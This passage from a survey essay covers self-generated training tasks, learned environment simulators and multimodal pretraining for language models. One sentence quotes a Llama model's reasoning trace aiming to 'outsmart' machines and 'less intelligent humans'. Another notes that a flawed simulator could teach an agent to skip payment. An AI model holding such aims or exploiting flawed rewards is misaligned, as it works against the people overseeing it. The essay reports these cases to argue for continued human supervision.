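
People supplied the interpreter, the three task types, the prompts, a list of forbidden software packages and one trivial program that returns its input unchanged, but no other problems and no answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. On tests similar to the practice tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps.

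Zhao and colleagues report that their best 7-billion-parameter model beat earlier models trained on human-written problems, the best of which scored 48.6. But their model started from Qwen's coding base model, while the earlier one started from Qwen's general base model. Starting from the same general model, Absolute Zero scored 46.8. On a Llama model, training on human-written problems also did slightly better, scoring 20.5 compared with 19.2. Problems that a model writes for itself therefore seem nearly as useful as human-written ones, but these comparisons don't show that they are better.

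Learning to write better tasks also contributed little. When the team trained the general base model only to solve tasks, it still scored 45.4, 1.4 points less than when it also learned to write them. The Llama model wrote in one unsettling reasoning trace that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that people still need to supervise such training, even if they no longer write the tasks.

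### R-Zero, with a vote as the checker

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a base model without using the interpreter. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the training label. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers match the label, and it is reduced when the questions are too similar. In each round the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where three to seven of its ten answers matched the label.

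In *R-Zero*, people chose the subject and wrote the prompts, the reward formula and the filtering rules. According to the project page, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters went from 42.6 on mathematics benchmarks to 48.1 after one round, 48.4 after two and 49.1 after three. The first round provided 5.5 of the 6.5 points gained. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 49.2 to 53.4, 53.8 and 54.7 over the same three rounds.

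Performance eventually fell with more rounds of training for every model size Huang and colleagues tested. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked after the third, and its score then dropped to 46.5, losing about two-fifths of its gain.

Bad labels are one likely reason. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each round and treated its answers as correct. By that standard, the accuracy of the labels chosen by vote fell as the questions got harder, from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

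The same test gives a rough measure of the gap between checking and solving. In the first round, the vote was right 79% of the time and the untrained model's own answers were right 48% of the time, a gap of 31 points. The gap was 16 points for the model that labelled the second round and 18 points for the model that labelled the third. The exact figures are uncertain because each round had only 200 questions and GPT-4o makes mistakes, but the big drop after the first round matches the pattern of the gains.

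R-Zero is still useful as preparation for training on human data. RL on a human-labelled mathematics set alone brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 49.0, almost the same score that R-Zero reached without labels. Two rounds of R-Zero followed by the human data brought it to 51.3. Three rounds followed by the same data brought it to only 49.6, even though the third round had slightly raised the model's score before it trained on the human data. The larger model still benefited from the third round.

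Other self-play systems have kept improving for different numbers of rounds. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, reports clear early gains, but after the second round its results depended on model size. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, was still improving in its fifth round, when average accuracy reached 56.6%. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses a version of R-Zero's loop in which the question writer gets a few human examples to guide it.

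### SPADE, which builds whole environments

A model that invents tasks using only its own weights may run out of new ideas while it still has more to learn. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the model human documents. One model reads a passage and writes a complete environment in Python, including how it responds to each action and when it gives a reward. The model also writes a hint, then plays the environment with and without the hint. In one task about audio settings, the average reward was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it. A large difference suggests that the task is possible but not yet easy, so it increases the model's reward for writing the task. This difference accounts for 40% of that reward, and the other 60% comes from a simpler rule that favours tasks the model wins about half the time.

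For SPADE's main experiment, people supplied 15,000 documents on mathematics and science, six categories of skill, the prompts and the training algorithm. The average score of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters rose from 50.2 to 58.3 across eight benchmarks. The same model reached 53.0 after training on *RLVE*'s hand-built environments. Four of the benchmarks consist of generated puzzles fairly similar to the games the model had trained on, and these account for 82% of SPADE's gain. Science and coding scores rose by four to five points, while scores on two AIME competitions rose by about one point.

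SPADE's gains lasted through most of its 400 training steps, but without either the documents or the memory of its earlier environments, performance peaked at around step 111 and then declined. The best average was 53.5 without the documents, and the model at one point wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Without the memory, the best average was 53.2. Training on a fixed set of environments written by the much stronger GPT-5.5 gave 53.0, with a peak at around step 175.

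The worst version had the documents but no memory and no training in writing environments. It scored 40.5, almost ten points below the untrained model, so practising on self-made tasks can make a model worse. Liu and colleagues selected each version's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks they report, which inflates the scores somewhat, but hardly enough to explain differences this large.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can keep improving for a while on environments it writes itself. It is also further from "zero data" than the other two systems, because the new ideas come partly from thousands of human documents. Even late in training, only about a third of the environments were of useful difficulty, meaning the model won between 20% and 80% of the time. Nobody has shown what happens well beyond 400 steps. Liu and colleagues expect a limit, since a model can't write an environment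 too complex to express in its context.

### Synthetic problems compared with real ones

Variety may matter more than whether a person wrote the problems. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on either 25,000 real programming contest problems or 20,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic set had 5,000 problems of each of four types. Three of the types came from Absolute Zero, and the fourth asked the model to find an input that makes a program fail a test.

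The models trained on the synthetic set did better on mathematics and solved more coding problems when they had ten attempts at each. Adding real problems didn't have the same effect, as performance levelled off early with both 25,000 and 81,000 of them. The variety of synthetic problems also mattered. The four-type set gave better results than 20,000 synthetic problems of a single type in mathematics and at ten coding attempts, but slightly worse results at a single coding attempt.

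A separate and much larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, wrote the problems, so this was not self-improvement in the strict sense. It wrote each problem from a snippet of existing code, then made it harder or easier depending on how often a weaker setting of the same model solved it in 32 attempts. Each problem went through up to six versions. Revising problems this way produced about four times as many usable ones as writing the same number independently. Among problems of a single difficulty, medium ones worked best overall. Sancaktar and colleagues also built 1,012 chains of easy, medium and hard versions of the same task, but these helped only slightly more than unrelated problems of the same difficulty.

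### Why Go was easier

Zhao and colleagues compare their method to AlphaZero's self-play at Go. The main difference lies in what decides whether an attempt succeeded:

| System | Source of new problems | What decides success | Can the decision be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The opponent's moves | The rules of Go | No |
| Absolute Zero | The model | A Python interpreter | Rarely, for the programs it allows |
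| R-Zero | The model | A vote among the model's answers | Yes, for about 37% of third-round labels |
| SPADE | The model, using human documents | Code that the model wrote | Yes, if the code is faulty |

The rules of Go determine the winner correctly however strong the players become, so AlphaZero could go far beyond human ability without anyone needing a better way to check its games. In R-Zero, by contrast, the model checks its own answers, so the checks become less reliable as the problems get harder. Most requests to a language model, such as to write a useful report or give good advice, have no exact rules for success.

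An equally strong opponent also keeps Go at the right difficulty, and every position the players reach is legal. But a model that writes questions can make them harder by making them ambiguous or impossible to answer, so all three language systems need filters or special rewards.

The goal in Go is also fixed, so a program improves whenever it wins more games, but a language model could invent endless programming puzzles and get better at them without becoming more useful. Go's fixed goal let AlphaZero start from random weights, because winning was a sufficient training signal. Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPADE, by contrast, all started with models that had already learned from human text what a sensible question looks like.

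Zhao and colleagues suggest formal mathematics as another environment. It is closer to Go than most subjects are, because proof-checking software can determine with near certainty whether a proof is valid. But there are infinitely many true statements, and most are dull. A model that sets its own problems would still need a way to choose theorems worth proving, which the proof checker can't provide.

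## Can a learned simulator stand in for a real environment?

SPADE writes its environments as programs. A developer can instead train a world model to predict the environment's responses directly. An agent can then practise against these predictions without a website, database or server. This would be most useful for systems that developers can't copy or reset, but the agent may learn things that are true only in the simulation.

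### Four kinds of world model

World models share a common form:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the current state, aₜ is the action and ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted next state. *Debugging code world models* (2026) gives an example from a Python program. If the state is x = 3 and the action is to run the line y = x + 1, y is 4 in the next state. Some world models also predict the reward.

Researchers use the term for at least four kinds of model. Some language models predict the text that a tool, terminal or website would send back. Others learn from records of running programs and predict how each line changes the variables. Video models such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 predict what a scene will look like after an action such as walking forward. Models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 predict abstract features of a scene instead of its pixels, so they don't have to predict details such as how every leaf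 will move.

A single web page rarely shows everything that matters, so language world models usually predict from the whole history of actions and replies.

### Practising inside a model

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) describes DreamGym, which trains agents this way. Suppose the task is to buy a blue shirt for under $20. The agent writes a search query. The simulator, a language model with 8 billion parameters, reads the task, the history so far and a few similar steps retrieved from earlier attempts. It reasons about what the query should produce, then writes a list of products. The agent clicks on one, the simulator writes the product page, and this continues until the agent buys something. The simulator then gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and GRPO or PPO updates the agent as usual.

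The simulator also generates new tasks by varying those that the agent completes about half the time. Its pages are easier to predict because they contain only the elements an agent could use, not the HTML code of a real page.

A simulator's errors compound over a long rollout, just as an agent's own errors do. If each reply has an independent 98% chance of being correct, a 50-step rollout has only about a 36% chance of being free of errors.

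Many of a simulator's errors are harmless. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team's report on a simulator of seven kinds of environment, accepts any plausible process number from a simulated terminal but requires the contents of a known file to be exact. Errors about lasting changes do more damage. If the simulator treats a file the agent deleted as still present, its later replies may build on the mistake. Errors that favour the agent are worse still. If a simulated shop accepts orders without payment, the agent will learn through RL not to pay.

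Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much such errors can matter. An agent's expected total reward in the simulator differs from its expected total reward in the real environment by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)².

Here ε_R is the simulator's largest error in predicting a reward, ε_P is its largest error in the probabilities of the next states, and R_max is the largest possible reward per step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.98 and R_max = 1, an agent can earn at most 50 in total. If the predicted rewards are perfect and ε_P is 0.02, the limit is 98, which is more than the agent can earn, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering the limit to 5, a tenth of the maximum, would require an ε_P of about 0.001. This is a worst case. Training may work with a much less accurate simulator, but only a test in the real environment can show whether it has.

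### How much real practice DreamGym replaced

Chen and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for an online shop (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld) and 165 tasks on realistic websites (WebArena-Lite). They tested the trained agents in the benchmarks' own environments. Averaged over the three models, the success rates with GRPO were as follows:

| Where the agent practised | Real steps during RL | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
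|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

So most of what the agents learned in simulation carried over to the real environments. Agents that practised in DreamGym first also did better on average after 5,000 real steps than agents without that practice did after 80,000.

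However, those figures leave out the real data used to train the simulator, which came from 3,600 to 5,200 recorded attempts per environment. At about ten steps each, that is 36,000 to 52,000 real steps. Counting them reduces the saving to between 30% and 50%. Many of the recordings were already public, so the team didn't have to collect them, but a developer entering a new field might have to collect their own. The simulator may not need so much data. On WebShop, an agent trained with a simulator that had learned from only 10,000 steps still succeeded more than half the time.

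On ALFWorld, agents that imitated 20,000 recorded steps averaged 67.2%, slightly more than agents that practised only in the DreamGym simulator. The simulator was much more useful on WebShop, where imitation gave only 33.3%.

The WebArena result is the least convincing. The team could run only four real sessions at once, and the benchmark scored some attempts incorrectly, so RL in the real environment was at a severe disadvantage. DreamGym's lead is also small, at about nine of the 165 tasks. The paper's text gives success rates above 30% on WebArena, but its results list 9.1% to 14.5%. The experiment suggests that a simulator can help when the real environment is hard to run, but it doesn't show that a simulator beats a well-run real environment.

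### Teaching the agent to predict

An agent can also learn to predict the consequences of its own actions without a separate simulator. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues start from expert demonstrations. At each step, the model proposes alternative actions. The team carries them out in the real environment and records the results, such as the error message after an agent enters an invalid date. The model learns to predict these results and then to imitate the experts.

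Across three models and eight benchmarks, this method beat imitation alone in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. The gains ranged from 0.9 points on a question-answering test to 18.4 on WebShop. They also carried over to less familiar tasks, such as an unfamiliar version of ALFWorld, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.1%, compared with 63.3% after imitation alone. After further training with RL on three of the benchmarks, the models that had first learned to predict results finished ahead.

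The method needs fewer demonstrations but more real interaction, because every alternative action has to be run in the environment. With an eighth of WebShop's demonstrations, it beat imitation learning on the full set. But it can record up to ten times as many alternative actions as expert steps, so it doesn't remove the need for a real environment.

Meta's Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), learned to predict what programs do. Its training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions, which recorded the variables after each line, and 3 million attempts by agents to fix code in real repositories. To find out what each kind of data added, Meta trained versions with 8 billion parameters:

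| Training data added in turn | Predicting a program's output | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Records of changes to GitHub projects | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Agents' attempts to fix code | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Learning to simulate Python made the model far better at predicting a program's output but no better at fixing real bugs. Training on the agents' attempts improved bug fixing by 3.7 points. However, the model learned to predict the agents' actions as well as the environment's responses, and larger language models had chosen those actions, so some of the gain may come from imitating the larger models. Training a version on the responses alone would separate the effect of imitation from that of learning to simulate the environment.

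*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports wider transfer. The Qwen team used RL to train a 35-billion-parameter model to predict an environment's next reply, one step at a time and without tools. The model then improved on all seven agent benchmarks they tried, including from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 62.3% to 71.3% on a test of function calls, which the training had not covered. When the model predicted in its reasoning what a command would do, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

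This is better evidence than Code World Model's that prediction helps an agent act. But the comparison is with the same model before the extra training, so it doesn't show how much the model would have gained from an equal amount of RL on something else. The model also learned to reason about an environment before predicting its response, whereas Code World Model's traces mostly trained that model to fill in the values of variables.

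*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards predictions that are close in meaning to the real reply, as measured by a separate model that turns text into numerical representations. Requiring a word-for-word match can waste effort, since two differently worded error messages may mean the same thing. The paper reports significant gains on ALFWorld and on τ² Bench, another agent benchmark, without expert demonstrations or rewards for completing tasks.

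### When a simulator beats the real thing

The Qwen team also used their model as a separate simulator, and in one experiment it trained a better agent than the real environment did. Two copies of an agent learned to gather information and put it into tables, one with a live search engine and the other with simulated results. In the first 60 training steps, the score for correct table entries rose from 34.0% to 45.6% with real searches and to 50.3% with simulated ones. Both copies were tested on real web searches.

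The simulated search engine was designed to give only part of each answer in its summaries, so the agent had to open the pages. By the end it was opening about four pages per task, while the agent with the real search engine had cut back to 1.5. That probably explains much of the difference, and a developer could get the same effect with a real search engine by shortening its summaries. The experiment doesn't show that invented search results are better to learn from than real ones with equally incomplete summaries.

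Practicing in a simulator without special instructions hardly helped an agent. Its score on Tool Decathlon, a test covering 32 software applications, fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. Researchers then gave the simulator a summary of each environment's hidden contents and told it to cause particular difficulties, such as incomplete results or failed requests. With these instructions, the agent reached 36.1% on Tool Decathlon, and its score on MCPMark, another test of tool use, rose from 21.5% to 33.8%. The instructions provided both facts and difficulties, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. They also came from successful attempts in real environments, so this practice still depended on real interaction.

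The Qwen team see more value in simulating situations that are rare, irreversible or impossible to copy than in saving money, which they say isn't their simulator's purpose. A terminal takes very little compute to run, while the simulator in the tool experiments had 397 billion parameters.

### Do simulators invent too much?

*Agent-World* builds its environments from working tools and databases because simulators based on language models tend to make things up and drift from how real systems behave. The Qwen team's own tests support this concern. When the team scored simulated replies against real ones from 0 to 100, its best model averaged only 58.7. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities measured, and search was the hardest environment, with a best score of 37.8.

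If a simulated search engine invents a plausible fact, an agent may remember it as true. The Qwen team avoid this by setting the search tasks in openly fictional worlds. One has a ranking of smartphones in 2029, with real brands but invented models. Each world has a database of 300 to 500 rows to keep its facts consistent. The agent has to search because it can't answer from memory, and it has less reason to confuse the invented facts with real ones. This works for learning how to search, but it wouldn't help an agent that needs to learn how one company's software behaves.

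*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* describes a trade-off between environments written in code, which are easier to control and check, and learned simulators, which can cover a wider range of situations. The better choice depends on the task. For example, a developer who can run a real terminal has little reason to simulate its output with a learned model, except to create difficulties that rarely occur naturally.

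Some simulators, such as those in SPADE, are programs written by a language model. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls these programs code world models, a term also used for something quite different, models that predict what code will do. When a file is deleted in a simulator written as a program, it stays deleted for the rest of the rollout. But if the language model got the rules wrong when it wrote the program, every rollout will repeat the mistake.

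### Is predicting text enough?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a model can't learn how the world works from text, because text describes the world in too little detail. He also thinks that predicting every pixel wastes effort on details nobody could predict. He wants systems that predict abstract features of what will happen and choose actions by comparing the predicted outcomes.

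Results from the best-known visual world models have so far been mostly about games and robots. Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft by practising inside a learned video model, Meta used V-JEPA 2 to plan the movements of robot arms, and Genie 3 generates scenes that people and agents can explore. These results don't show that practice in a visual world model makes a language model better at coding or office work.

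LeCun's objection is also weaker for that kind of work, because a terminal's state is text. For phones, websites and desktops, the Qwen team gave their model written descriptions of the screen instead of images. It scored 59.7 on these environments, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 61.1. The team attribute the gap to the other models' training on images, but its small size suggests that written descriptions capture most of what this test requires.

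Others think that language models already contain usable world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites a proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent that generalises across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. The proof doesn't guarantee that a developer can extract that world model and use it as a simulator. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between using a pretrained model as it is, often to search through possible plans, and training it further on real interaction.

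The evidence for using general models as simulators without special training is mixed. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 on the Qwen team's test of simulated replies, almost the same as the team's best model. But the choice of simulator also affects how much an agent learns. The team trained an agent in 4,000 simulated office and computing environments, based on a small number of real examples. With the team's specialised simulator, the agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model that scored 50.8 on the test of replies, the agent reached only 66.7 and 47.8. The team didn't try GPT-5.4 as the simulator, which would have been a fairer test of whether special training is necessary.

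A developer can also use a general model's predictions only to decide what to try. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) has an unmodified language model predict the results of proposed AI experiments from records of earlier ones. The paper then runs a few of the most promising experiments and adds their real results to the records for use in later predictions.

### Rehearsing for a particular job

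In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a model that builds simulations of the work it does for a particular user. The model would practise different strategies in these simulations and update its weights with whatever worked. Patel calls this dreaming. It would let a model use a lot of compute to make up for having very little real experience.

Patel's precedent is EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games. He says it would probably beat a person at an unfamiliar game if each had two hours to learn it. For every step the program took in the real game, it took dozens in simulation.

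An Atari game has fixed rules and shows the score, so a program can quickly detect wrong predictions. A workplace gives much less feedback. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a company automatically approves all expenses under $500. Practicing a thousand purchases in its own simulation could reinforce the mistake instead of correcting it.

Patel acknowledges that simulating the world is much harder than simulating a game. DreamGym offers some support for a modest version of his idea, in which a model trains in simulation first and then corrects its mistakes by training in the real environment. On WebShop, 5,000 steps in the real environment after the simulated training raised the average success rate from 63.8% to 72.5%. Some of that gain may come from training for longer, but we would also expect a gain if the real environment corrected errors the agents had learned from the simulator.

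## Does training on images, video and sound make language models more capable?

LeCun complains that text describes the world in too little detail. One response, simpler than building a simulator, is to pretrain language models on images, video and sound as well as text. This clearly lets a model do new things, such as read a photographed receipt or follow a spoken request. It is much less clear whether it also makes the model better at tasks where the question and the answer are both text, such as solving an equation or fixing a program. If it doesn't, no amount of video can make up for a shortage of text.

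### How images and sound become tokens

A language model turns each text token into a vector, a long list of numbers, so an image must also become a sequence of vectors. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, cut images of 224 by 224 pixels into patches 14 pixels square. This gives 256 patches, each with 588 colour values (14 × 14 × 3), and a single layer converts those values into a vector the same length as a text token's. The model then processes patches and text tokens in one sequence. Sound usually becomes a spectrogram first, a picture of how strong each pitch is at each moment, and software can divide that in much the same way.

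This design is called early fusion because the model processes text and images together from its first layer. In the more common design, late fusion, a developer takes a vision encoder (a separate model that has already learned to summarise images), connects it to a trained language model through a small extra layer, and continues training on images with text.

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models to compare the two designs. Early fusion did slightly better with small compute budgets, and the two were about equal with larger ones. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory. But the researchers trained both designs from scratch, so they did not test the main attraction of late fusion, which is that a developer can reuse an existing language model.

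The multimodal models' loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as in text-only models. It was proportional to C^−0.049, compared with C^−0.048 for GPT-3, so in both cases ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Developers can therefore plan multimodal training much as they plan text training, but the similar rates don't show whether training on images made the models better at text.

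### Competition for the same parameters

A model has a limited number of parameters, and those it uses to recognise faces may not help it with grammar. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, gave the standard definitions. Two modalities compete if a joint model does worse than two separate models, each trained on the same number of tokens of its own modality. If the joint model does better, there is synergy. In simplified notation, their law for the joint loss is

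L = ½(L₁ + L₂) − S + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the separate models, S is the synergy, and the last two terms measure competition, which shrinks as the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D grow. Suppose S is 0.05, α is 0.3 and there is enough data to ignore the last term. If competition adds 0.15 to the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters, it adds about 0.075 at 10 billion and about 0.038 at 100 billion. Joint training therefore starts to help somewhere between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, where competition falls below S. This point is the paper's "competition barrier".

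Aghajanyan and colleagues tested their prediction on speech and text with models of up to 30 billion parameters, and expected further scaling to increase the synergy. However, the law treats S as a constant, so it implies that any pair of modalities with a positive S will eventually benefit. It also averages over the two modalities, so it would show synergy even if speech gained a lot from text and text gained nothing from speech.

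Part of the competition comes from the model's design. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave text and images separate feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's capacity. This lowered perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, from 15.93 to 15.13 without increasing the computation per token. A mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, worked even better. Most of the sub-networks came to specialise in text without being assigned to it.

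### Adding images to a fixed amount of text

Tong and colleagues also trained models on 520 billion text tokens, either alone or with another 520 billion tokens of visual data. Adding video without captions gave slightly lower perplexity on web text than training on the text alone. Adding captioned images gave the worst perplexity of the mixtures they tried. They attribute this to the captions, which read differently from ordinary web prose, and found that the captions least like that prose did more harm. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because they compared only three sources of captions. When tested on a collection of notes less like the training text, every mixture compared less well with text alone than it had on web text.

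These models were trained on the same text but twice as many tokens in total, so the comparison can't show whether adding video uses compute better than adding more text would have. In a separate comparison at 10²¹ FLOP, the joint model had a lower perplexity than the text-only model (13.3 versus 13.6), but with mixture-of-experts models the text-only model's was lower (12.0 versus 12.3). I would call that a draw, and perplexity is only an indirect measure of reasoning.

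Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, used benchmarks as well. They gave each model 250 billion text tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. For their largest model, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, the average scores on 16 text benchmarks were as follows:

| Multimodal tokens added | Score after all the text | Score after 250 billion tokens of any kind | Extra compute needed to match text-only loss |
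|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 44.8 | None |
| 25 billion | 45.5 | 44.5 | 4.7% |
| 50 billion | 45.2 | 44.1 | 9.8% |
| 75 billion | 46.0 | 44.4 | 16.9% |

With the amount of text fixed, the models also trained on images scored slightly higher, but they used up to 30% more compute. With compute fixed, the text-only model scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher. Both differences are small compared with the noise. For example, the text-only model's score on one spatial benchmark fell from 40.3 to 36.0 between its last two checkpoints. So training on images did little harm to text ability, but a developer who cared only about text would have done at least as well by spending all the compute on text.

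### What the pictures themselves contribute

Captions are text too, so a gain from training on captioned images may come entirely from the captions. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead authors, separated the effect of the images from that of the text by training pairs of models on the same text in the same order, with the same amount of compute. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received a meaningless filler token in place of every image patch.

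The images made almost no difference to the models' performance on ordinary text. The gap in loss on text-only documents averaged 0.006%, and average scores on 15 general language benchmarks were nearly the same. The images did help the models predict text that accompanied a picture, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplied that advantage by about 1.8. This is evidence that models get better at using images, but it doesn't show that images improve their performance on text alone.

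Spatial reasoning was the exception. On 15 benchmarks that describe spatial problems in words, the largest model scored 44.3% when trained with images and 39.9% when trained with filler. Over the course of training, the images helped most with locating objects, following routes and planning a sequence of moves. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks into a given arrangement, the model trained with images succeeded 27.6% of the time, compared with 21.0% for the model trained with filler. The image-trained model still made elementary mistakes, such as trying to pick up a block with another on top of it.

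This is the best evidence that training on images can improve reasoning in text, because nothing but the images differed. The effect is modest and doesn't grow steadily with model size. The gap was 3.6 points for a model with 128 million active parameters but only about 1.2 points for models several times larger. Scale helped far more than images did, raising the score of the model trained without images from 15% to 40% on the same benchmarks. Images gave little consistent benefit on questions about everyday physics, where one might expect them to matter most.

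### Reading pages as pictures

*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that training on images of document pages consistently beats training on text from the same documents, across several starting models and benchmarks. Turning a page into plain text can garble its equations and usually discards its figures and layout, so the image may hold information that the text lacks.

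This doesn't conflict with the filler experiment, where both models had the full text and the pictures were ordinary web images. In a scientific paper, the figures are often part of the argument. But some of the gain may only make up for poor text extraction. If a better converter preserved the equations and tables, the advantage of page images would shrink to what the figures contribute. Developers would also need to compare each method's compute, since the number of tokens in a page can differ greatly between image and text.

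### What text already teaches about vision

The benefit of text training for visual tasks is easier to find. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han et al., 2025) reports more than 100 controlled experiments on what language models learn about the visual world before they are trained on images. It distinguishes perception from reasoning about what is perceived. The reasoning ability comes mostly from pretraining on code, mathematics and academic writing, and a model can apply it to images once it has a vision encoder. This helps explain why late fusion works so well, and why a model already trained on a lot of text has less to learn from images.

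Tong and colleagues likewise found that adding text to a fixed amount of visual data made a model better at generating images, while adding visual data hardly changed its text ability. The benefit to image generation may depend on training on text and visual data together. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) describes an image generator that started from a small Qwen model pretrained on 36 trillion text tokens. After training on images, it did about as well as the same design started from random weights.

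### Is video a vast reserve of data?

Tong and colleagues argue that text is close to running out and that huge quantities of unlabelled video remain unused. They don't estimate how many tokens this video would provide, but their settings give a rough figure. They sampled one frame per second at 224 by 224 pixels. At 256 tokens per frame, an hour of video comes to about 920,000 tokens, close to Dwarkesh Patel's figure of a million. About 330 million hours would therefore match the 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for human text. A website that received 500 hours of video a minute would collect that much in 15 months.

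These tokens aren't equivalent to text tokens. Sampling 24 frames a second instead of one would multiply the count by 24 but add little information, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Even at one frame a second, most of the 3,600 frames from an hour-long lecture with 40 slides repeat a slide the model has already seen. Speech at 150 words a minute comes to about 11,000 tokens an hour, so even if people talked throughout all 330 million hours, the transcripts would total less than 4 trillion tokens, or just over 1% of the stock of text.

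Video can show what people seldom write down, such as how a cloth folds or how a room looks from the other side. Tong and colleagues tested this with questions about images. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of other data, including unlabelled video, did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone. General video also improved a model's predictions of what a moving robot would see next more than additional robot recordings did. But these are visual tasks, and the only sign of a benefit to text was the slightly lower perplexity on web pages.

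Uncaptioned video may also be a poor way to connect what a model sees with what it reads. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small classifiers on pictures and recordings of digits. One task was to give the last digit of the sum of a pictured number and a spoken one, which requires both inputs. The classifiers learned this only from paired examples, and only after seeing about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. Unpaired examples helped with simpler tasks once there were enough pairs to go with them. Classifiers are very different from language models, but the result suggests that a developer would need some well-described video to benefit from the rest. A soundtrack already pairs sound with images, though people on film often talk about things that aren't on screen.

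Visual training can use enormous amounts of data. Tong and colleagues estimated that the best number of training tokens grows with the number of model parameters, N, as N^1.13 for text and N^1.70 for images. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters therefore raises the ideal ratio of visual data to text by a factor of about 14, or about 5 with a mixture-of-experts design. Video is abundant enough to help meet this demand, but developers would still need the compute to process it. These estimates also extend well beyond the model sizes that the team trained.

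### Where sight pays, and what developers report

The clearest gains are on tasks where the model receives an image. When Wu and colleagues doubled the multimodal data in their first study from 25 to 50 billion tokens, the largest model's score on reading text in photographs rose from 13.9% to 28.0%. The same model did worse on charts, answering only 6.2% of questions about them correctly after training on 25 billion multimodal tokens.

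None of these controlled experiments measured whether vision helps with computer use. It seems likely to help, since a button's position or a greyed-out menu may not appear in a page's text, but the Qwen team's simulator did nearly as well with written descriptions of screens as the best model did. The benefit is probably largest for software whose contents are hard to describe in words, such as a drawing program.

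Developers mostly claim that adding other modalities reduces text ability only slightly. The Qwen team's Omni models accept text, images, sound and video, and each report compares one with a similar model built with fewer modalities. In the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Omni model scored 86.6 on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and its counterpart scored 89.3. On GPQA, a science test, the Omni model scored 69.6 and its counterpart scored 70.4.

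The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) calls its larger model "on par" with its text-only counterpart. The Omni model trailed on ten of 12 text benchmarks, tied on one and led on one, with an average deficit of 1.2 points. The largest deficit, five points, was on a test of long documents. Its only lead was in following instructions, which the report credits to later training, including RL, and not to sound or images.

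*Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) reports better results. The model scored 81.5 on the same instruction-following test and 92.6 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. These were the highest scores on both tests among the six models compared, including its counterpart Qwen3.8-Flash. This is a gain in text ability, but the report presents it as evidence that the model has kept its text skills. The two models may also have been trained differently after pretraining, which could easily explain a lead on two benchmarks.

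## Can a model keep learning once it is in use?

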